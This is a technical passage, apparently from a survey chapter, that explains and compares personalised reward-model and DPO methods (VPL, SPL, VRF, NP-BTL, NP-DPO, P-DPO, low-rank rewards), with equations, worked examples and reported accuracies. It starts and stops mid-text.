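"Evidence" is a statistical term for the likelihood on the left. The inequality is the one behind EM, with the Gaussian $q$ in place of the type probabilities. The first term on the right measures how well the reward model predicts the user's choices when its vectors are drawn from the encoder's Gaussian. The second is a penalty for moving that Gaussian away from the prior. A confident, unusual estimate of a user raises the bound only if it improves the first term by more than it increases the penalty. The two sides differ by the KL divergence between $q$ and the exact distribution of $z$ given the choices, so improving the encoder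 tightens the bound.

If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the penalty for one coordinate with estimated mean $m$ and variance $v$ is $\frac{1}{2}(m^2 + v - 1 - \log v)$. It is zero when $m = 0$ and $v = 1$, and 0.69 when $m = 1$ and $v = 0.36$. Since 0.69 is about $\log 2$, the second estimate is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the probability of the user's choices.

In practice, each training step draws one vector and uses it to predict a further comparison by the same user. The draw is $z = m + \sqrt{v}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, so gradients can pass through $m$ and $v$ to the encoder. With $\kappa$ as the weight on the penalty, the loss is

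$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w;z) - r(x,y_l;z)\big) + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

### The language-model version

Poddar and colleagues use a frozen language model to turn each prompt and response in the context set into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A small network combines the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses into a representation of the comparison. A self-attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each item in a set, merges the comparisons into a single mean and variance. To score a new response, a second, fine-tuned copy of the language model produces its embedding. A final network takes this embedding and $z$ as input and outputs the reward.

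Resampling the contexts proved essential with larger datasets. Each training comparison appears four or eight times, each time with a different context set from the same user. If a comparison always came with the same context set, the networks could memorise the pairing. Varying the context set helps them learn what all of a user's choices have in common.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a reimplementation of VPL that sets the variance to zero during evaluation, so it scores responses with the mean vector alone. This makes the results repeatable but ignores the uncertainty about the user.

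### Results with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues found no large dataset of real users with divergent preferences, so they built a simulated one from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 response pairs. GPT-4 had scored each response for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In the new dataset, UltraFeedback-P, each user is assigned one of these attributes and always prefers the response that scores higher on it.

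The two-user version has one user who values helpfulness and another who values honesty. The researchers removed every pair on which the two agreed or either was undecided, leaving about 4,000 pairs. The four-user version uses all four attributes and excludes only the pairs on which all four users agreed and, for each user, the pairs that user scored as a tie, leaving about 7,500 pairs per user. The researchers also made a simpler dataset about pets, in which two groups disagree only about whether dogs are better than cats.

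The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly for the given user. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three runs, and the Llama-2-7B figures come from one run.

| Reward model | Pets, disputed pairs (GPT-2) | Two users (GPT-2) | Four users (GPT-2) | Two users (Llama-2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 63.27 | 49.84 | 53.48 | 47.17 |
| Distributional (mean-variance or categorical) | 70.62 | 49.57 | 52.92 | 49.51 |
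| VPL | 100 | 74.75 | 61.49 | 76.41 |

With two users, the filtering guaranteed that any single reward, including the pooled one, would be about 50% accurate, because the users disagree about every pair. It also made the users easy to tell apart. They choose without noise, and with two users every answer reveals who gave it. The context sets came from a fixed list of 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama, which is more like a standard survey than ordinary conversation. With four users, some questions can't distinguish between particular users, and VPL's advantage shrinks from 25 points to 8.

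Misidentifying the user was probably not the main source of error in the two-user test. When Poddar and colleagues trained on a single user who valued honesty, the pooled model was 77.0% accurate and VPL 77.2%, so almost a quarter of the predictions were wrong even with only one user. The single-user result also shows that VPL loses little accuracy when everyone agrees.

One experiment tested how VPL handles inconsistent answers by flipping some of the answers in the context sets at test time. VPL still beat the baselines with 25% of answers flipped, and longer context sets made it more robust. A simple majority vote shows why length helps. If each answer points to the right one of two types 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with three answers and 95% with nine. With half the answers flipped, the context contains no information, and VPL did only as well as pooled training.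 The training data contained no noise. The test users had the same few types of preference as the training users, so the experiment does not show how VPL would handle new types.

The listed settings for UltraFeedback-P put $\kappa$ at 0, which removes the penalty from the loss. The encoder and reward model behind the headline language results were therefore trained only to predict choices, and nothing kept the encoder's variances meaningful as measures of uncertainty.

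### Putting users' rewards on one scale

A reward model that ranks responses correctly for every user can still be a poor basis for training a policy. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of each user's rewards. If a user's choices contain no noise, they don't determine the size of the differences between rewards either, because larger differences always fit slightly better. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced rewards on vastly different scales. When one policy learns from all of them, users whose rewards are on a larger scale can dominate the training.

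Their remedy is to replace the raw reward with the expected probability of being preferred:

$$\tilde r(x,y;z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y;z) - r(x,y';z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y'$ is an alternative drawn at random from the data. The new reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one user's rewards for three responses are 4, 2 and 0, and another's are 40, 20 and 0. The conversion changes them to 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21 for the first user and 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 for the second, which removes nearly all of the tenfold difference in scale.

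The converted reward is a single user's Borda count, calculated from predicted choices, so it depends on the comparison set and compresses strong preferences. The compression is useful when large reward values are an artifact of training, but it discards information when one user cares more about a choice than another user does.

### A policy conditioned on the vector

Poddar and colleagues tested this remedy in simulated control tasks, where a policy chooses a robot's actions and users compare the states the robot reaches. They trained a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, which picks an action $a$ based on the current state $s$ and the user vector $z$. During training, $z$ comes from the prior, and the reward model uses the same $z$ to score states. At deployment, the encoder infers $z$ from the user's answers.

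In a maze where users wanted the robot to reach different places, the policy trained on pooled rewards settled on a wrong goal. VPL with converted rewards came close to a policy that had access to each user's true reward. Dividing each user's rewards by their average failed badly, while dividing by the maximum worked reasonably well. VPL also outperformed the baselines in a task where a household robot had to put a bowl where its user wanted it, with 100 simulated users who ranked five locations in different orders.

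The language-model experiments measure reward accuracy but don't train a policy. If a policy were trained on user vectors drawn from the prior, those vectors might not resemble any user's, because with $\kappa = 0$ nothing keeps the encoder's vectors close to the prior. A developer could instead train the policy on vectors inferred from actual context sets.

### Choosing questions by information gain

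Questions on which all users agree reveal nothing about their differences, whereas in the earlier example with reward gaps of +2 and −2, a user's answer reduces the uncertainty about their group from 1 bit to 0.53 bits on average. VPL can look for good questions by maximising the information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy $H$ (a measure of uncertainty) of the user vector:

$$I(z; \text{answers}) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answers}}\big[H(z \mid \text{answers})\big]$$

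The method samples many candidate sets of two to eight questions. For each set, the encoder processes every possible combination of answers, from 4 for two questions to 256 for eight, and the method chooses the set with the largest gain. The calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, although real users would rarely give some of them. It is also done only once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their earlier answers.

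In simulated control, half as many chosen questions as random ones were needed to reach the same performance. In their appendix, Poddar and colleagues describe a larger reduction, with about two chosen questions matching about eight random ones. They did not test the procedure on language models. It relies on the encoder's variances, so it would need a model whose variances reflect real uncertainty.

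### When the reward model ignores the vector

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL often stops using the user vector. The encoder gives every user the same mean and variance, and the reward model behaves like an ordinary pooled one. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from variational autoencoders, the image and text models that inspired VPL.

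The loss itself can favour collapse. In the example with gaps of +2 and −2, knowing a user's group raises the average log-probability of a choice on a conflicting pair by 0.33. To separate the groups, the encoder might give them means of +1 and −1 with a variance of 0.36, which adds a penalty of 0.69 when $\kappa = 1$. With one predicted comparison per context set, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the loss is lower if the encoder treats everyone alike. If eight predicted comparisons shared one penalty, as in the bound for all of a user's choices, the gain would be up to 2.6 and separating the groups would lower the loss.

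This suggests using a small $\kappa$, but Kim and Kim found that making the penalty small isn't enough to prevent collapse. They tested weights of $3\times10^{-7}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, and measured collapse by active units, the share of coordinates whose mean varies noticeably across context sets. With two user types and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the shares were 0%, 88% and 14%, respectively. With four types, the share was 0% at every weight, for both this model and a larger one.

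Kim and Kim suggest two reasons, besides the penalty, why the reward model might ignore the user vector. First, noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the vector is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns not to use it. Second, the reward model also receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without information about the user.

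Kim and Kim report very different results from Poddar and colleagues, partly because the data differ. Kim and Kim's two-type dataset has 55,636 training examples, and pooled training reaches about 62% accuracy on it, which shows that the types agree on many pairs. A context set of such pairs gives less information about the user. The accuracies in the two papers are therefore not comparable, and VPL's success on heavily filtered pairs doesn't show that it would work on ordinary ones.

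### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim test the encoder on a fictitious user, whom they create by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every comparison of a context set. The encoder's output doesn't change in a collapsed model, but in a working model trained on the pets data, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed about the same. Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), encourages this second pattern by adding a loss that is lowest when the two means point in opposite directions and the variances match.

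SPL also lets the distribution of the user vector take more complex shapes than a Gaussian. It passes the vector through a short series of invertible transformations, each of which shifts and rescales it. To guide them, the encoder outputs a further list of numbers, $c$ for the original comparisons and $c_{\text{swap}}$ for the swapped ones, which the method splits into two parts:

$$c_d = \tfrac12(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac12(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

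The part $c_d$ changes sign when the user's choices are reversed, so it carries the direction of the user's preferences. It controls only the shifts. The part $c_s$ doesn't change when the choices are reversed, and it controls only the rescaling. Finally, the reward model uses the user vector to rescale and shift the response's embedding, instead of taking the vector as an additional input.

The table shows accuracy with $\kappa = 3\times10^{-6}$, followed by the share of active units in brackets.

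| Method | Two types, 3B model | Four types, 3B model | Two types, 8B model | Four types, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% (88%) | 57.0% (0%) | 62.7% (91%) | 57.1% (0%) |
| SPL | 63.3% (93%) | 61.6% (82%) | 63.7% (97%) | 62.2% (96%) |

SPL prevented collapse in every setting and took under 2% more training time than VPL. But active units are a weak measure of success: with two types, VPL had about 90% of its units active and was still only 0.1 points more accurate than pooled training. Even SPL gained only about one point with two types, compared with about 4.5 points with four. When Kim and Kim supplied only two to four comparisons per user, the gain with four types fell to 1.2 points.

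The transformations seem to matter more than the swap loss that gives the method its name. On the larger model with four types, every version without the transformations collapsed. When the transformations and the new way of using the vector were both in place, adding the swap loss raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.2%. On the smaller model, however, the swap loss raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.6%.

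Enforcing the mirror pattern too strictly can also waste part of the vector space. Real users agree about a lot, such as preferring a correct answer to a garbled one. The fictitious opposite of such a user prefers garbled answers, so the swap loss reserves space for a preference that no real user has. Kim and Kim give the loss a very small weight, which probably limits this waste.

*VISTA* (2026), a method that infers user vectors from survey answers, adopts the swap loss and adds a more direct test for collapse. The test compares predictions made with each user's own vector against predictions made with the vectors shuffled between users. If shuffling makes no difference, the model isn't using the vectors. *VISTA* also refines the encoder's first estimate of each vector with 100 optimisation steps on the user's own answers, because an encoder trained on the whole population may fit an individual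 poorly.

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) found that VPL also collapsed in long control tasks with many possible states. They also criticise it for needing annotators' identities and a fixed number of questions per user. The first objection applies to any method that combines evidence across a person's choices. The second is less serious for language models, since Poddar and colleagues' version for four users accepted between two and eight comparisons.

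### Variational Reward Factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) keeps VPL's probabilistic user vector but restricts how it can affect the reward. In Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), every user's reward is a weighted average of the same few learned reward functions, and the vector determines only the weights.

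The encoder produces a separate Gaussian for each comparison in the context set and multiplies them together. In each coordinate, the combined mean weights every comparison by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If one comparison has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, their precisions are 1 and 4, and the combined mean and variance are both 0.2. Adding a comparison always reduces the combined variance, even if it conflicts with the others, so the combined variance can reflect inconsistency only if the encoder gives the individual comparisons larger variances. The encoder seems to do this to some extent. Of two users with ten comparisons each, the one with more varied preferences had an average standard deviation of 0.56 and the other 0.36.

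Each shared reward function $k$ also has a Gaussian in the same space, called a preference basis. VRF measures how far the user's Gaussian is from each basis by the squared Wasserstein distance, which for these distributions is

$$W_k^2 = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\|m_u - m_k\|^2 + \|s_u - s_k\|^2\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates, and $m$ and $s$ are the means and standard deviations of the user ($u$) and the basis ($k$). The weight on reward function $k$ is proportional to $e^{-W_k^2/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest basis. Lee and colleagues present this as a way to take uncertainty into account, but if all the bases have the same standard deviations, the user's uncertainty adds the same amount to every squared distance and cancels out of the weights. Otherwise, greater uncertainty moves weight towards bases with larger standard deviations.

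Uncertainty has a clearer role in the training loss. For a given comparison, let $\delta_k$ be the reward gap according to function $k$, and let $\bar\delta$ and $V_\delta$ be the mean and variance of these gaps under the user's weights. VRF predicts the user's choice with

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi V_\delta/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a user's weight is split evenly between two reward functions with gaps of +3 and −1. The mean gap is 1, which would normally give a probability of 73%, but the variance of 4 lowers it to 65%. The gradient with respect to the mean gap also shrinks by about a fifth. Users whose weights are spread over several functions therefore have less influence on training, but only on comparisons where those functions have different gaps. Two further terms in the loss keep the bases apart and keep users' Gaussians close to them.

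Lee and colleagues tested VRF with a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users, each of whom applies a personal mix of ten existing reward models. The Reddit summary data and PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, record real people's choices. These are the accuracies on unseen users:

| Data | Pooled | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
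| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 94.6% | 91.5% | 96.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% |

VPL did worse than pooled training on every dataset. Lee and colleagues attribute this to posterior collapse, but collapse alone should make VPL perform about the same as pooled training, so the user vectors may have been adding noise. VRF did best on every dataset, and its largest gain came on the most diverse simulated users. That test suits VRF unusually well because PersonalLLM builds each simulated user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, as VRF assumes. On real people's choices, VRF's gain over pooled training was two points or less.

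VRF also adapts quickly to a new user because it needs no optimisation. Once the language model has processed the context set, computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for other methods that fit each user by gradient descent.

The ablations suggest that the variance-adjusted loss matters much more than the product of Gaussians. Average accuracy on PRISM across seen and unseen users fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below pooled training, when the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss replaced the variance-adjusted one. Replacing the product of Gaussians with a plain average over the comparisons lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points across the datasets.

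## NP-BTL and NP-DPO, which condition rewards and policies on a few choices

A personalised reward model can rank responses for a user, but the developer still needs a policy to write them. Kobalczyk and colleagues infer a user vector from a few comparisons and use it to personalise both the reward model and the policy. Their reward model, NP-BTL, resembles VPL's but describes the user with a single vector instead of a probability distribution. (BTL stands for Bradley-Terry-Luce, another name for the Bradley-Terry model.) NP-DPO uses the vector to adjust a language model's internal activations, so that one policy can write differently for each user.

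### Learning to predict from a small set

"NP" stands for neural process, a type of network that learns to make predictions from small datasets. For example, a neural process could be trained on temperature records from many towns, predicting some of each town's readings from a few others. Given three readings from a new town, it could then predict temperatures for the rest of the year, whereas ordinary training would fit one curve to all the towns. In NP-BTL, each user corresponds to a town, and the user's choices correspond to the readings. *Group Preference Optimization*, an earlier method, used a separate network in a similar way to predict a whole group's preferences from a few examples.

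The encoder computes the user vector from $n$ comparisons as

$$z = h_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_1(y_{w,j},\, y_{l,j})\right)$$

The network $h_1$ turns each comparison into a list of 256 numbers, and $h_2$ turns the average of these lists into the vector $z$. Because of the averaging, the encoder can handle any number of comparisons, and their order doesn't affect $z$. The reward network then takes a response and $z$ as input and outputs $r(x,y;z)$.

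Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a user at random.
2. Draw a context set of up to 10 comparisons and a target set of 20 from that user's choices.
3. Compute $z$ from the context set.
4. Adjust the encoder and the reward network to make the target choices more probable under the Bradley-Terry model.

The loss doesn't penalise the vector, which removes one cause of the collapse in VPL, but not the others. When the context set is empty, the loss is the ordinary pooled loss. With a few comparisons, NP-BTL in effect pools over the users who might have made those choices. Its predictions can therefore reflect uncertainty about the user, but the vector doesn't come with a variance that a developer could use to choose further questions.

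Averaging discards the number of comparisons. Ten comparisons that all point to the same type can produce the same vector as one, even though ten noisy answers are much stronger evidence. The E-step in EM-DPO avoids this by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Kobalczyk and colleagues also use a sum in their language experiments, after a self-attention layer that combines information across the comparisons. *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations* (2026) describes other neural processes in which each prediction can draw directly on the individual context items.

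### From the vector to a policy

NP-DPO computes a user vector in the same way. For each attention block in the language model (a layer that combines information from different words), a second network converts the vector into a multiplier and a shift for every feature in the block's output. If $o_m$ is the output of block $m$, the adjusted output is

$$o'_m = \gamma_m(z) \odot o_m + b_m(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. This technique, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), dates from 2017 and first served to answer questions about images. If a feature has an activation of 2, a multiplier of 1.5 and a shift of −0.5 change it to 2.5. Another user's multiplier of 0.1, with no shift, would reduce it to 0.2 and almost switch the feature off.

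Multiplying a block's output has the same effect as rescaling the rows of its last weight matrix, so each user effectively gets a slightly different network. But the developer has to store only one language model, the encoder and 256 numbers per user, whereas EM-DPO needs a policy for every type of user.

The training loss is DPO's with the context set $C$ as an extra input to the policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

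The reference policy is the same for every user. The derivation of DPO still works because the intractable sum $Z$ depends on the prompt and now the context set, but not on the response, so it cancels as before. The comparisons in the loss come from the target set, and the gradients pass through the language model into the encoder, so both are trained together. For a new user, the encoder processes the context set once, with no gradient step, and the multipliers then stay fixed.

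The multipliers work only in the language model they were trained for. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss but replaces the vector with a written summary of the user's preferences, which other language models can also use.

### Tests with simulated users

In the earlier simulation with a numerical scale, the two types of user disagree only about the upper half of the scale, where one prefers higher numbers and the other prefers lower ones. They disagree on half of all random pairs, so a single reward can be right at most 75% of the time. NP-BTL was 75.2% accurate when given no comparisons, 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten.

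For their language test, Kobalczyk and colleagues used UltraFeedback and the same two types of user as in VPL's two-user test, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty. They too kept only pairs on which the two types disagree, about 28,800 for training and 3,500 for testing, so any pooled model averages 50% accuracy across the two types. Scoring above 50% shows only that the method obtained some information about the user.

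A better benchmark is a separate model for each type, trained only on that type's choices. With ten comparisons, NP-BTL nearly matched these models. NP-DPO, applied to Gemma-2B, a small open language model, also improved steadily as the context set grew. However, the NP-DPO test measured how well the policy's implicit reward ranked existing responses, so it doesn't show whether users would prefer the text that the policy writes.

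NP-BTL again matched the separate models at ten comparisons when the data included a third type of user, who valued truthfulness, though the vectors for these users overlapped somewhat with those for users who valued honesty. In another test, each user weighted the scores in their own way. Accuracy rose with more comparisons across the whole range of weightings, so the method isn't limited to a few discrete types.

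Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is simple, the language model is small and the FiLM design is only a prototype. To fit policy training into the memory of a single GPU, they reduced the context set to at most six comparisons and the target set to eight. The encoder relies on text embeddings from Llama-3-8B, which is larger than the policy's language model.

### How much a comparison reveals

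Context sets drawn from ordinary data would be less informative, because helpful responses also tend to be honest. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate how much this matters for two equally common types of user. Each response has two normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$. Type 1 users always choose the response with the higher first score, and type 2 users always choose the one with the higher second score.

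After one comparison, there are two possibilities. If the chosen response has one higher score and one lower score, the choice reveals the user's type. If it has the higher score on both, either type would have chosen it, and a guess about the type is wrong half the time. The differences between the two responses' scores are also normal with correlation $\rho$, and a standard result gives the probability that both differences have the same sign as $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$. Half of this is the error rate of the best possible guess:

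$$\text{error after one comparison} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The error is 0 at $\rho = -1$, where every pair is conflicting, and 50% at $\rho = 1$, where none is.

Their paper stops at one comparison, and the extension to several that follows is not in it. A pair is conflicting with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A single conflicting pair settles the user's type, so the type stays unknown only if all $k$ pairs in the context set are ones on which the types agree. For independent pairs this has probability $(1-q)^k$, and a guess is then wrong half the time:

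$$\text{error after } k \text{ comparisons} = \frac{(1-q)^k}{2}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Conflicting pairs | Error after 1 | Error after 3 | Error after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 75% | 13% | 0.8% | below 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | below 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 21% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 43% | 31% | 11% |

Ten random comparisons are therefore enough at a correlation of 0.7, but not at 0.9. Knowing a user's type helps only on conflicting pairs, where a pooled model is right half the time, so personalisation can raise accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most $q/2$, where $q$ is the conflict rate. This limit is 25 percentage points in the numerical simulation, 13 at a correlation of 0.7 and 7 at 0.9.

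The same reasoning gives a benchmark for NP-BTL in the numerical simulation, where half the pairs are conflicting. A perfect learner that knew both types' rewards would have an accuracy of $1 - \frac{q}{2}(1-q)^k$.

| Comparisons | NP-BTL | Perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.98% |

NP-BTL needed about three times as many comparisons as the perfect learner to reach the same accuracy. It came closer to the optimum in another simulation, where it received the two scores directly and had to identify the type from one pair.

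Noise makes identification slower, because a choice on one conflicting pair no longer reveals a user's type with certainty. Suppose users choose their favourite in a conflicting pair 88% of the time, as with the earlier reward gaps of +2 and −2, and the other pairs carry no information. At a correlation of 0.7, the lowest possible error in identifying a user's type is 40% after one comparison and about 10% after ten, compared with 37% and 2.7% without noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, pairs on which the types agree can help slightly if one type has a stronger preference, since that type will choose the favourite more consistently.

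More types also require more comparisons. Suppose there are three equally common types, one type disagrees with the other two on every pair, and each type is equally often the odd one out. Even without noise, the error is 1/3 after one comparison and $(1/3)^k$ after $k$, whereas with two types a single conflicting pair is enough. Since $k$ answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ types, the 1,024 types produced by ten independent yes-or-no preferences need at least ten questions, even if they are perfectly chosen.

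### Training data with few conflicts

A low conflict rate affects training as well as inference. With one comparison in the context set, the user's type can improve a prediction only if the context pair and the target pair are both conflicting. If the conflict rate is $q$, this happens with probability $q^2$, which is one case in 16 when $q$ is 25%. In the other cases, the encoder gets no useful signal about how the types differ.

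Kobalczyk and colleagues trained NP-BTL on three versions of the helpfulness and honesty data, in which 50%, 75% and 100% of pairs were conflicting. They tested all three models on conflicting pairs only. The model trained on the 50% data did much worse than the other two, and every model became less accurate as the share of conflicting pairs in its context sets fell. If the qualities users care about are strongly correlated, well under half of pairs would conflict.

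*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found a similar problem with much larger models. Its researchers trained Llama models with supervised learning and DPO to favour one of four cultural values, then measured how often the trained model beat the original when judged by that value. With response pairs sampled in the ordinary way from one model, the win rates were 49–68% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 50–59% for a 70-billion-parameter model. With responses sampled to differ from each other, they rose to 70–96% and 64–87%. The target value was known, so the ordinary pairs were a poor training signal even with no user type to infer.

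A developer can also make context sets more informative by choosing which questions to ask, as Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest for future work. *VISTA* selects the survey question that should reveal most about each user's other answers, and stops when the remaining questions are expected to reveal little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about eight of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the accuracy gain from a full set of answers. On PrimeX, a smaller survey of opinions and beliefs, it used a quarter of the questions and achieved 63% of the gain.

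The same idea works for pairs of responses. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) simulated students who chose between answers in six teaching styles. Selecting pairs using earlier students' sessions and the current student's choices removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret caused by showing random pairs.

### Conditioned policies on larger models

NP-DPO's multipliers are one of several ways to feed a user vector into a language model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use a more compact design based on LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. They insert the user vector between the two:

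$$\Delta W = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,A$$

All users share $A$ and $B$, and each number in $z$ strengthens or weakens one shared direction of change. An encoder computes $z$ from a few examples, and training splits each user's data into a context set and a target set, as in NP-DPO. But the method learns from responses that suit the user rather than from comparisons.

Any such method needs a check that the user's data affect the output in the right way. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a simple check, which is to give each test user another person's context. This lowered a one-billion-parameter model's score for word overlap with the user's own writing from 34.1 to 31.9, below the 33.1 of an unpersonalised model.

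The evidence on DPO policies with user vectors is less encouraging. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested a design close to NP-DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. A frozen text encoder summarised a simulated user's earlier prompts, and a learned linear map turned the summary into a soft token, a vector placed before the prompt as if it were a word. They used DPO to train the map and the language model together on data from 4,000 users.

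Each user's writing style indicated which response style they preferred, but the pairing was random, so the model had to learn it from feedback. Personalised responses scored higher than unpersonalised ones for some users and lower for an equal number. A classifier that instead chose a style instruction for each user won 1.4 times as often as it lost, so the prompts contained usable information. Spohn and colleagues attribute the personalised model's lack of overall improvement to noisy training signals and a text encoder that captures topic better than style. Prompts are also less direct evidence of preferences than the comparisons NP-DPO uses.

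*VISTA* obtained a small gain with real people's survey answers. It turns the user vector into 16 soft tokens for a frozen Llama-3-8B. The network that produces the tokens first learns to imitate explanations by people who hold the opinion it predicts for the user. It then trains with a personalised DPO loss on pairs of explanations that take opposite sides. For 686 unseen respondents to PrimeX, the generated text matched the respondent's own opinion 1.2 percentage points more often than text based on the average user vector. But for opinions that most respondents shared, it matched 2.1 points less often.

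The largest test with human judges used P-DPO, a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). P-DPO has no encoder. It learns soft tokens for each user in the training data, along with a generic set for everyone else, by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{user's tokens}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{generic tokens})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the generic tokens get no direct training, and their accuracy fluctuated wildly. Only seen users get personal tokens, so the method has just the generic ones for an unseen user. NP-DPO could adapt to that user from a few comparisons.

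In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with P-DPO on the PRISM data, which contain about 45 ratings per person. They then invited 530 of the same people back to compare four models blind. Participants chose the P-DPO model's first response 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a model trained with pooled DPO and 22.0% for the original model. The difference between P-DPO and pooled DPO narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore came from training on a diverse group's feedback rather than from adapting to the individual.

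## Low-rank reward models and user weights on shared features

VPL and NP-BTL need an encoder because a neural network mixes the user vector with the response, and nobody can work backwards from a user's choices to the vector by hand. Low-rank reward models restrict how the vector can enter the reward. Every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few learned features, and users differ only in their weights:

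$$r(x,y;w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\phi_k(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ come from a network that all users share, and the weight vector $w$ is the user's latent factor. "Low-rank" refers to the table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each response. With 1,000 users, 10,000 responses and five features, 55,000 numbers determine all ten million entries. Recommender systems have long used the same assumption to predict film ratings. (VRF has the same form, but computes the weights with an encoder.)

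### Fitting a new user by logistic regression

Once the features are fixed, each comparison matters only through the difference $d = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ between the features of the chosen and the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the choice a probability of $\sigma(w^\top d)$, so fitting a user with $n$ comparisons means minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-w^\top d_j}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

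This is logistic regression with no intercept. The loss is convex, so it has no poor local solutions like those EM can get stuck in. The second term is a regularisation penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$.

Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and a user makes five choices. The table shows how much more of each feature the chosen response had.

| Comparison | Detail | Warmth |
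|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | −2 |

The user likes both warmth and detail. In the third comparison they gave up one unit of detail for three of warmth, so their weight on warmth is probably more than a third of their weight on detail. In the fifth they gave up two units of warmth for two of detail, so their weight on warmth is probably less than their weight on detail. Any weights whose ratio is between these limits rank all five pairs correctly. Without a penalty on large weights, doubling such weights always improves the fit, so the best weights are infinite.

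The user faces a sixth pair, in which the first response has one more unit of detail and two fewer units of warmth than the second. They should choose the first if their weight on warmth is less than half their weight on detail, but the five earlier choices don't determine whether it is.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Predicted chance of choosing the more detailed response |
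|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 29% |
| Approaching 0 | Infinite | Infinite, 0.6 times as large | 0% |

With a weak penalty, the model makes a high-confidence prediction about a question that the data don't settle. A strong penalty can make its predictions too uncertain. At $\lambda = 1$, the model gives the user's third choice a probability of only 64%, although the user may have had no doubts about it.

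Setting the gradient to zero shows where the weights come from:

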